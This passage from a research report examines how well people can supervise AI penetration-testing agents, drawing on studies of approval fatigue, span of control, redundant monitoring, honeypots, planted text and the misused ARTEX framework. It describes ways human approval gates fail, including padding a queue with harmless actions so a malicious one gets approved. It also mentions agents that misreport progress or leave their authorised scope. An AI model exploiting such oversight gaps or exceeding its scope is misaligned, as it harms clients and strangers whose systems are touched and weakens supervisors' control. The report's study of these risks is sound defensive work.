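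These differences leave the detection rate in live testing very uncertain, but they give little reason to assume that it is high. In the invented example at the start of this report, a supervisor of three agents noticed 90 per cent of failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people noticed 45 per cent of silent defects. At that rate, the supervisor's expected misses would rise more than fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.033 per shift.

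Besides the honest mistakes discussed so far, people can miss deliberate wrongdoing by an agent. *Coding With "Enemy"* studied this problem with more than 100 developers.

Catching a mistake in a later review also helps less in penetration testing than in software development. A developer can usually fix a defect before anyone uses the code, but a break-in has already happened by the time someone reviews it.

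## Does asking for more approvals make supervision safer?

Asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions makes supervision safer only while that person still reads the requests. Each extra agent adds requests, so a person supervising many agents sooner has more than they can read. Beyond that point, another request can do harm by taking attention from the few that need it.

### How an approval gate works

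An approval gate sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a command, the gate checks it against a list of rules and either runs it, refuses it, or pauses the agent and shows the command to a person for a decision, which is known as escalation. The person can allow the command, refuse it or, in many products, tell the software not to ask about such commands again. By default, Claude Code asked before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

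The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent asks eight times a shift, three agents produce 24 requests and twenty produce 160. Eight is modest, since Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. The requests also arrive mixed together, so two in a row may concern different clients, machines and passwords. Each agent stops working until its request is answered. Approving the request restarts the agent at once, while refusing often means explaining what to do instead, so a busy supervisor always has a reason to approve.

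### Signs of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means judging requests less carefully as they pile up. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused fewer planted dangerous commands later in a session. Other research shows how such a decline happens.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or being open to attacks that would make them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge (some reports involved both). One request read "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Public reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't report the dangerous commands they refuse. They do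 suggest that fatigue often leads people to turn approvals off.

Practitioners describe the same drift. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". People probably overstate their own care, so the true figures may be worse. However, 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

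Many people stop approval requests by granting standing permission. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Anthropic found that nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run any or almost any command. A supervisor who does this for ten agents is still listed in the procedure as the person who approves their actions.

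In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent, and the average number of comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains the results. However, they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents were updated during the study, so better code could also explain why reviewers approved more and commented less.

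### Alert fatigue in security operations centres

Security teams faced this problem long before they used AI agents. Analysts in a security operations centre check alerts from automated tools for signs of intruders, and most of the alerts are false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, cites measurements from one large centre where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

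False alarms outnumber real ones largely because attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that flags every attack and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless events will produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. *Cry Wolf* (2020) states that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95 per cent, and cites research showing that frequent false alarms make people perform worse. Approval queues can be similarly unbalanced, since if one request in 100 is dangerous, "yes" is the right answer to the other 99.

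Experienced analysts can still judge alarms accurately. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of a working security operations centre. They correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83 per cent of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. They may have been recognising familiar patterns, which would help less with an alarm they had never seen. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues that found false positives had little effect on operations, so researchers disagree about how much harm the volume of alarms itself does.

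In *99% False Positives*, a qualitative study of analysts' views, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) argue that alarms people can interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions. A small experiment in *ContextBuddy* (2025) gives this some support. A tool that pointed people to the relevant features of an alert raised accuracy from 65 to 87 per cent and cut the average time per alert from 187 to 142 seconds. A second version of the tool did not improve accuracy, so extra context does not guarantee better decisions.

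### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned approval fatigue into a formula. The chance that a reviewer judges request number ℓ correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to request C, the reviewer makes no mistakes. Each request after that lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent and stays there. With C = 25, reliability starts to fall at request 26 and reaches 20 per cent at request 65.

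The table applies this to agents that each make eight requests per shift. It also assumes, for illustration, that one request in 100 is dangerous and that the dangerous ones come at random points in the shift.

| Agents | Requests per shift | Average reliability | Reliability at the last request | Dangerous requests approved in 100 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 65% | 20% | 28 |
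| 20 | 160 | 42% | 20% | 92 |

Going from ten agents to twenty doubles the work and more than triples the dangerous approvals. If two supervisors split the ten agents, each would review 40 requests with an average reliability of 94 per cent, and dangerous approvals would fall from 28 to about five.

The other way to shorten the queue is to escalate less. Suppose the supervisor keeps all ten agents, but an automatic filter approves the 40 requests that look safest and sends the other 40 to the supervisor. If the escalated requests include 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the supervisor catches 94 per cent of those, or 85 per cent of the total. Escalating all 80 would have caught 65 per cent. The filter approves some dangerous requests, but the supervisor misses fewer because a shorter queue is less tiring.

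A filter that picked requests at random would make supervision less safe, because the supervisor would catch only 47 per cent of the dangerous ones. In this example, escalating only the riskier half catches as many dangerous requests as escalating everything if that half contains about 69 per cent of them. The case for escalating less therefore depends as much on the filter's accuracy as on the reviewer's fatigue. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous request in five, so withholding requests without knowing which ones matter always loses some that the reviewer would have caught.

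Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions that an AI had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64 per cent of the actions, and 42 per cent of the risky ones still went ahead. When the guard escalated everything, 57 per cent of the risky actions went ahead. In the model, if the guard escalates most routine actions, an attacker who puts 50 harmless actions before a malicious one gets the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time.

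All of these results follow from a curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. The actions were deliberately difficult, and one author labelled all 125. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Their best performance was below the worst the model predicts, so a short queue may not be enough to ensure careful judgement.

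### Rules that people write themselves

If approving requests one at a time wears people down, they might do better to decide once, in advance, what agents may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which the paper calls overreach, and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

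One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model first approved eight harmless actions and sent the group the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group started by writing four rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Every action | AI check first | Own rules |
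|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Share approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when those actions came up, and they mostly said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

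Fatigue is a poor explanation, because this group answered fewer requests than the first. Selection explains part of the gap, since anyone who wrote "never" about private data wasn't counted for those requests. But 31 of the 35 people in this group got the request to buy travel insurance, and 61 per cent of them approved it, compared with 35 per cent of those who decided case by case. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt it already protected them. Yan's data aren't enough to tell, though the groups reported similar levels of control.

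People in the case-by-case group saw only 18 requests each, well below the capacity of 25 in Turan's example, but still approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly nine in ten participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Without that item, the approval rate falls from 40 to 32 per cent. The participants also had no money or data at risk. But they approved many actions after reading a plain description of each, so they may have been judging whether an action seemed helpful instead of whether they had asked for it. A tester can make the same mistake by approving a promising exploit on a machine outside the scope.

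A security team can set a rule such as "never touch the payroll server" in advance and have software enforce it, whereas "ask before running an exploit" leaves supervisors to make the decision during the busiest part of the shift.

### Asking about consequences

A team can choose which requests to escalate by considering what each action could damage and whether anyone could undo it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request show whether the action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings kept for actions that can't. Deleting a file that has a backup then needs less attention than permanently changing a system setting.

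In penetration testing, an action can do irreversible harm even if it alters no data. In the survey, 98 per cent of respondents were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, because reading changes nothing. But if an agent reads a stranger's customer records, the reading itself is harmful, and restoring a backup can't undo it. A team that ranks requests by consequence therefore has to consider whose data an action touches as well as what it alters.

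Approving plans cuts the number of requests much further. One decision covers many steps, and people seem to give it more thought, since users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single requests. But in a penetration test, each break-in can reveal machines that weren't in the plan, so the supervisor would need to approve a new plan each time the agent gained access to something. They would also need a way to tell whether the agent had kept to the previous one.

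A third approach is to change what the request shows. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that used a long chain of commands to replace one word in a file. The "don't ask again" option would have allowed the same kind of edit to any file. Their alternative, YoloFS, bases its requests on the file the agent is trying to access, and holds all changes aside until the user has seen the results. On 112 routine tasks, it made 0.4 requests per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. A program answered those requests, so the test doesn't show that people would judge them better. The method also suits a tester's own computer more than a client's server, where nobody can hold an exploit aside for later review.

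Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report. The recipient and file name are both fine, and nothing in the request reveals the problem, which arose several steps earlier.

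| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The further improvement from showing a stated consequence rather than a log might be due to chance, since the adjusted difference of 8 points has an interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. With either display, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps. Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would be in real testing.

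Requests that show more information take longer to judge. The 80 requests from ten agents take about 22 minutes of a shift at 16 seconds each, and 44 minutes at 33 seconds each. If fatigue depends on effort as well as on the number of requests, supervisors who see more information with each request should get fewer requests. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that existing products give the richest information with file edits and plans, while the single-command requests that make up most of the load often show one line of raw code.

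### What fewer requests give up

Each approval request that a team removes is also a lost chance to catch harm. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies for deciding when to request approval, with a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve after each request. The ranking of the policies changed with how quickly the reviewer was assumed to tire. The paper concludes that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, and that approval protects only against the effects the reviewer is asked about.

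In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused just six of those 116. Adding human review after the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers did worse on the commands that the software missed than on the rest, so they added little protection on the commands that needed a second check.

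That result concerns commands that were obviously dangerous. A command-checking program is no better than a tired tester at determining whether an address on the client's list really belongs to the client. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and much of penetration testing involves such changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once under the automatic check but goes back to reviewing by hand when the work affects other teams. A tester could similarly leave routine scanning to the software and personally approve the first attack on each new machine.

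A team can measure whether that approval is worth anything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the written policy admits. It proposes planting wrong but harmless requests among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect and counting how many the reviewers notice. A security team could do this while its testers supervise three, six and twelve agents. It would need a few dozen planted requests at each level to tell a detection rate of 90 per cent from one of 60 per cent. If it planted them too often, testers would start to look for them. But the team would have a fatigue curve fitted to its own people, which Turan's model lacks.

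## What do studies of managers and supervising teams show?

The span of control is the number of subordinates, human or artificial, who answer directly to one supervisor. Writers on management were arguing about its limit long before anyone ran a team of robots. The early rules came from army custom and arithmetic, and put the limit at about six. Researchers who later counted found some supervisors with two subordinates and others with ninety. The reasons for that difference are more useful to a security team than either number.

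### The rule of five or six

The management consultant V. A. Graicunas published the best-known argument for a small span in 1933. His paper, *Relationship in Organization* (reprinted as Graicunas, 1937), points out that supervisors count their subordinates but forget the relationships among them. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone and with both together, when either may behave differently. He also has to bear in mind what each thinks of the other.

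With n subordinates, a supervisor has n relationships with individuals and n(n − 1) relationships between one subordinate and another to keep in mind. There are also n(2^(n−1) − 1) relationships with groups, because Graicunas counts each group once for every member. The total is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1),

which comes to 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five, 222 for six and 490 for seven. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick turned this into a rule that nobody can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, people whose work interlocks.

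Graicunas's arithmetic is correct, but the limit doesn't follow from it. He assumed that a supervisor can follow at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. His evidence for mental limits was that most people can repeat no more than about six digits after hearing them once.

His exception for routine jobs that people do separately has held up better than his limit. He accepted larger spans for these jobs because the count grows very fast only where subordinates' work interlocks. A British infantry general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

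By Graicunas's formula, a tester whose twelve agents attack the same network has 24,708 relationships to manage, while a tester with twelve agents at twelve unrelated clients has 12. Neither figure measures a tester's workload, since most of the groups of agents that the formula counts never form, and agents don't behave differently to impress a colleague. But agents are harder to supervise when their work is connected. If one agent finds a password and three others use it, the tester can't judge those three agents' logs without knowing what the first agent found.

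### Why the rule lost its authority

Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, complained that principles of management come in contradictory pairs, as proverbs do. A small span supposedly makes an organisation efficient, but so does having few levels between the people who do the work and those who decide, and small spans create more levels. He described two plausible plans for the same small health department. One adds a chief inspector and a head nurse to spare the health officer the details, while the other removes both posts because every approval has to pass through them. He also noted that advocates of a small span had proposed three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they chose the number, though Graicunas had given an explanation that assumed its conclusion.

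Teams of agents face the same trade-off. In ARTEMIS, the system from the university test, the supervisor receives reports from one lead agent, which may have eight sub-agents working under it. The supervisor's nominal span of control is one, but a sub-agent's uncertainty about an address reaches the supervisor only if the lead agent passes it on.

Joan Woodward studied more than 200 British industrial firms and found that a manager's span of control (the number of direct subordinates) varied widely with the work. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) reports that chief executives in her study had a median of six direct subordinates and at most 12, while first-line supervisors in mass production had 50 on average and some had 90. Woodward also found that successful firms with the same kind of production had similar spans.

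Meier and Bohte then tested these ideas on 678 Texas school districts between 1994 and 1997. The districts averaged 13.8 teachers per school administrator and 2.4 school administrators per central office administrator. Schools had fewer teachers per administrator where staff had more varied roles or teachers left more often, and more teachers per administrator where teachers were experienced or the district was large.

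Pupils scored slightly higher in districts with wider spans, by about one point on average for every ten more teachers per administrator, after adjustment for poverty, class size, teachers' pay and other factors. Contrary to Woodward's finding, districts whose spans were unusual for their circumstances did better than those with typical spans. The data can't show that wide spans caused the better scores, because a district with few problems may need fewer administrators.

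Test scores measure output, so they are comparable to the number of vulnerabilities a security team reports, not to the share of errors its supervisors notice. *The Many Faces of Span of Control*, an analysis of nearly 600 public bureaucracies, found some evidence that a structure that helps with one goal can hinder another. A span of control that maximises findings could therefore be too wide for supervisors to catch an agent that leaves its scope.

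### Which conditions do security agents meet?

Together, these studies suggest that one person can supervise many subordinates when the work is routine and the jobs don't depend on each other. It presumably also helps if the supervisor can see at a glance whether a job went well, as is often possible on a production line.

Security agents meet the first condition only for part of a test. Scanning a list of addresses is much the same from one client to the next, but how to break in depends on what the scan finds. Luther Gulick, who co-edited the book that reprinted Graicunas's paper, thought that managers in stable organisations could supervise more people because experienced staff need less watching. An agent may have done thousands of scans, but when its developer replaces the underlying model, the supervisor in effect has an entirely new staff to watch.

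Separating the agents' jobs can give the tester more to remember. If twelve agents each work on a different client, no agent's work affects another's, but the tester must remember twelve scopes, twelve sets of exclusions and twelve emergency contacts. Assigning all twelve to one client leaves only one scope to remember, but the agents can affect one another's work, which makes their logs hard to untangle. Giving each agent its own part of one client's network partly avoids both problems, until an agent finds a route from its part into another.

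The ease of checking varies most. A script can confirm that an agent has read a planted string, so one person could supervise a great many agents that produce only such findings. It is harder to check that a server belongs to the client, which nobody can confirm at a glance. The same tester might manage thirty agents during scanning and three during exploitation, so a single figure for agents per tester would hide the difference.

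### How agents differ from staff

In some ways agents are easier to manage than people, because they don't tire or resent control. Graicunas thought that managers ended up with too many direct reports partly because ambitious subordinates wanted direct access to the boss, and agents don't create that pressure.

But human subordinates do much of their own supervision. A tester who sees an unfamiliar company's name on a login page will probably stop and ask, if only because continuing could be a crime. A manager with six testers relies on them to raise problems like this. Agents don't reliably report trouble, as ARTEMIS's supposed login showed.

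Agents also work faster than people, which makes a headcount misleading. Suppose a human tester makes ten decisions a day that could harm somebody, so a manager of six is responsible for 60. If agents work eight times as fast, six of them make 480 such decisions in an eight-hour day, or one a minute. The manager's span is still six, but the old way of managing is no longer possible. Copies of one model may also share faults, so six agents may provide less varied judgement than six people.

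### A formal model of the best team size

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, uses the economics of incentives to work out how large a team of agents should be. A system designer chooses the number of agents, n, and how strongly to reward them. Each agent decides how much effort, in the form of computing resources, to spend. The designer can't observe anyone's effort, only the team's total output with some error added. The variance of that error, which is a measure of its typical size, is

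G(n) × σ² / m,

where σ² stands for how hard performance is to measure in general, G(n) for how much harder it gets as the team grows, and m for the amount of monitoring a supervisor does.

Each new agent adds output but makes the measurement less accurate, so rewards depend more on luck. Ray assumes that agents dislike this. The designer must then compensate them for the risk or weaken the link between output and reward, in which case they make less effort. Beyond some size, the loss exceeds what another agent would produce. If G(n) = A × n^γ, with γ greater than 1, the best size is

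n* = (q / (2γcσ√(Ark)))^(2/(γ − 1)).

Here q is the value of a unit of output, c the agents' cost of effort, r their dislike of risk and k the supervisor's cost of monitoring. When γ is 2, halving the cost of monitoring doubles the best team size, and doubling the measurement variance halves it.

Ray also treats r as a preference for safety. A designer who cares more about safety chooses a smaller team of agents and less monitoring in total. The formulas imply that monitoring per agent stays the same, because the team and the total monitoring shrink by the same proportion.

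The model's assumptions limit how far this applies to a human supervisor. All the agents are identical and respond to rewards. The supervisor is an AI agent that can supply more monitoring at a constant cost per unit, whereas a human tester has limited hours. The model includes only output and costs, so the designer loses nothing when an agent harms an outsider.

The result depends mostly on the requirement that γ exceed 1, meaning that error grows faster than the team. If agents' errors were independent, the variance would grow only in proportion to n, and the model would have no best team size because adding another agent would always help. The variance grows faster when errors are correlated. For ten agents whose errors each have a variance of 1, the total variance is 10 if the errors are independent but 55 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Ray's argument for a limit is therefore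 strongest for agents that cooperate or share faults. Ray assumes this growth in error and doesn't measure it, so a security company can use the model to see which way team size should move, but not to calculate the right size.

### Should supervisors share their agents?

Two testers who have twenty agents between them can take ten each, or either can deal with whichever agent needs help next. Sharing shortens the wait. Suppose each tester's agents ask for help 9.6 times an hour at random moments, and each intervention takes five minutes on average. Each tester is then busy 80 per cent of the time. If ρ is that share and s the average length of an intervention, the standard queueing formulas give an average wait of

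s × ρ / (1 − ρ) for two separate queues, and s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) for a shared one.

Agents wait 20 minutes with separate queues and about nine with a shared queue. The testers do the same amount of work in both cases, but with separate queues one tester may sit idle while agents wait for the other.

This comparison assumes that both testers can help any agent equally fast. In practice, a tester who takes over a colleague's agent first has to find out what it has done. Suppose half the interventions in the shared queue go to the tester who doesn't know the agent, and catching up takes one minute or two.

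| Arrangement | Average intervention | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 5 min | 80% | 20 min |
| Shared, no catching up | 5 min | 80% | 9 min |
| Shared, 1 minute to catch up | 5.5 min | 88% | 19 min |
| Shared, 2 minutes to catch up | 6 min | 96% | 71 min |

One minute of catching up removes nearly all the benefit of sharing a queue, and two minutes make sharing far worse than keeping separate queues, because busy testers have little spare time. Sharing is much safer at a load of 60 per cent, where the average wait is 6.5 minutes even with two minutes of catching up, compared with 7.5 minutes for separate queues. The formulas exaggerate long waits for small teams, since an agent that is already waiting can't make another request, but the comparison still shows how quickly lost context can cancel the gain from sharing.

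The experiments with robots and drones don't settle which arrangement is better. In the exercises by Porat and colleagues, three people sharing three drones missed fewer vehicles than one person with the same drones. That result shows the value of more people, but it is little help in deciding whether each person should have had their own drone. If catching up takes longer with more agents to remember, as Olsen and Goodrich expected, a shared pool makes catching up slower because both testers have to remember all twenty agents.

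Waiting time also doesn't measure errors. A tester who doesn't catch up on an agent's history will answer quickly but may approve an exploit that a colleague had just decided against. Two testers can also give the same agent contradictory instructions. Simon thought the old principle that nobody should have two bosses was unrealistic. He found it easier to defend a narrower version, in which a subordinate who receives conflicting orders should know which one person to obey. A team could follow this version by making one tester responsible for each agent. A colleague would step in only in an emergency or for requests that need no history, such as one about a crashed scanner.

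### Does a second watcher help?

Both testers could watch all the agents instead of dividing them. If each notices 60 per cent of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they notice 84 per cent, because both overlook only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. Experiments suggest that people who watch automation together often notice fewer failures than they would if their misses were unrelated.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared 48 people working alone in a flight simulation with 48 two-person crews. An automated aid told them when to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did no better than individuals on either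 measure.

Neither adding the word "verify" to each instruction nor telling people in training that they must verify made a difference. Training that explained these errors reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so no crew had a second person who only watched. A security company probably wouldn't have one either, since the second tester would have agents of their own.

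One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a team than alone. In an experiment with 46 people at a simulated chemical plant, those who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process cross-checked it significantly less than those who worked alone. They were also more likely to miss unexpected failures. People who had a crewmate but expected feedback on their own monitoring checked more than those without feedback. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that in one study of this kind, the two members of a team together checked no more than one person alone.

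Cymek then studied people who check one after the other, as two radiologists do when they read the same breast scan. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rare letter E. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and pairs showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than expected from two people working independently. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, though both numbers were tiny.

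In the second experiment, second inspectors saw scripted marks that appeared to come from a colleague. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the colleague had lost concentration. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6, so part of the gap may come from extra effort by first inspectors, who knew somebody would see their marks. Once the marks stopped, second inspectors found about a third of the targets, which was not significantly fewer than the others. Pairs still did much better than individuals.

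The results for pairs probably differ so much because the tasks do. Cymek's inspectors had only one task, while the flight crews and chemical plant operators had several. In an earlier experiment by the same group, in which participants did several tasks at once, second checkers who could see a reliable colleague's verdicts checked substantially less themselves, although pairs still found more defects than individuals. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied the same problem in *Lean back or lean in?* with a robot as the first inspector, which is closer to the situation of a tester reading findings that a validation agent has already passed.

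For penetration testing, this favours a second opinion from somebody who hasn't seen the first. Before an agent's first exploit on a new machine, two testers could each judge the request without knowing the other's answer. A tester who sees only that a named colleague has approved the request is in the same position as Cymek's second inspectors, but with more distractions. Even separate judgements aren't independent if both testers rely on the same wrong address list.

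Having two supervisors watch every agent should also be compared with dividing the agents between them. Suppose detection falls linearly from 90 per cent with three agents to 60 per cent with twelve, the invented figures used earlier. Two supervisors with six agents each would then notice 80 per cent. If both watched all twelve, the second would have to catch half of what the first missed to match that. In the flight simulation, the second person made no measurable difference.

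## What does an active opponent change?

In most of the research described so far, nobody was trying to fool the machines. A penetration tester's agents work in systems whose owners may have prepared for intruders, and the agents themselves do things that a real intruder would do. An agent's report, its log and even the agreement of ten agents are therefore less informative than they would be in office work.

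### Decoys and hostile text

A honeypot is a decoy system with no real purpose, so anyone who touches it is suspect. Companies used honeypots against human intruders long before AI agents existed. Against an agent, defenders can also plant text on the target to influence what the agent does next, because it receives both its supervisor's instructions and the contents of a stranger's web page as text. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces this idea to late 2024, when three groups of researchers showed that planted text could expose attacking agents, disrupt their work or turn them against their own task. Developers have since been training models to resist such text.

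An agent that resists hidden instructions can still be deceived by false facts. *Optional Traps* (2026) excludes hidden instructions by design and uses only ordinary fake assets, including a fake login that raises an alarm when used. An agent that finds such a login and tries it is behaving sensibly. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a decoy that adapts its answers to what the agent has already done, which keeps the deception consistent over many steps. A supervisor reading the log of an agent caught in it might see what looks like steady progress.

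*Rouxii* (2026) measured how often agents recognise decoys by comparing each verdict with what the researchers had set up. Its testing agent correctly identified 97 per cent of open-source honeypots when given specific clues about what to look for and 19 per cent without them, according to *Say Shibboleth*. The higher figure is probably close to a best case, because anyone can study open-source honeypots and list their telltale signs, while a company that builds its own decoy can avoid them.

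Suppose an agent breaks into four real servers and five decoys. If it recognises 19 per cent of decoys, it will spot one and report eight break-ins, half of them worthless. If it recognises 97 per cent, it will usually report only the four real ones. Even a small number of decoys on a network can take up much of a report, because defenders often design them to attract intruders.

Human testers fall for decoys too, so agents differ mainly in how far a supervisor can trust their summaries. If a human tester says that a server holds nothing interesting, the supervisor can ask what they saw, and the server's owner can't easily have dictated the answer. An agent's summary may contain a conclusion that the target's owner planted. The raw record of commands and responses is better evidence if the agent can't edit it, but it takes much longer to read.

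Suspicion can also cause mistakes. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) notes that an attacker may use much of a limited budget on decoys, and that an agent can use signs of deception to decide whether a machine deserves more effort. But if an agent on an authorised test wrongly dismisses a real server as a decoy, that server goes untested even though the client paid for the test. The report then contains no finding about the server for a reviewer to check.

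How much decoys protect a real network is less certain. *Optional Traps* notes that few studies compare a network with decoys to an equally well-secured one without them. Without that comparison, researchers may credit a decoy with stopping an agent that failed because the defenders had also fixed a weakness.

### When attacking is normal behaviour

In most jobs, strange behaviour is a useful warning. An accounting agent that starts guessing passwords has plainly gone wrong, but a penetration-testing agent may guess passwords for hours because the client asked for it. In the autumn of 2026, testers and criminals used the same software, which showed how little can be learned from behaviour alone about whether the work is legitimate.

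In July 2026, a pseudonymous developer published ARTEX, an offensive agent framework distinct from ARTEMIS, the system in the university test. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes how it works. An operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The agents record their findings in a shared graph, and the operator has relatively little to do after the start. The developer intended ARTEX for authorised testing, but criminals and spies were using it within weeks. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used it to speed up work they already did.

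ARTEX does little to conceal its activity. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) calls its traffic "forensically noisy". In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, the security consultant Justin Elze cites a case from Google's investigations in which ARTEX triggered hundreds of logged events while trying to take control of one web server. An alarm for attack-like behaviour would catch that intruder, but it would also go off throughout an authorised test. The supervisor of such a test has to establish who owns the target, which can't be determined from the traffic.

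The systems where these agents do best are often those whose ownership is least clear. According to the FBI, ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, services that connect two companies, and old applications. In one case, attackers who had compromised customers of a cloud backup service gained access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate customer accounts on a shared system). An authorised agent could follow such a connection into systems its client doesn't own without anything unusual appearing in its log.

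The client's own defenders have a similar problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports Amazon executives' view that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. During an authorised test with ARTEX, those traces would no longer distinguish the testers from an intruder using the same software. The defenders would have to ask the supervisor, who would need to know what every agent was doing at that moment.

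### Faster than anyone can read

In late October, the security company CrowdStrike described a spying campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). According to Trent's summary in *ARTEX at Scale* (2026), a single ARTEX controller directed attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Commands ran at more than 1,500 an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports a slower pace of over 270 commands in an hour.

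The table shows what these rates would mean for a supervisor who needed ten seconds to read and judge each command.

| Source of the commands | Commands per hour | Time between commands | Time to read one hour's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 40 | 90 seconds | 7 minutes |
| ARTEX, as seen by Huntress | 270 | 13 seconds | 45 minutes |
| ARTEX, as seen by CrowdStrike | 1,500 | 2.4 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes |

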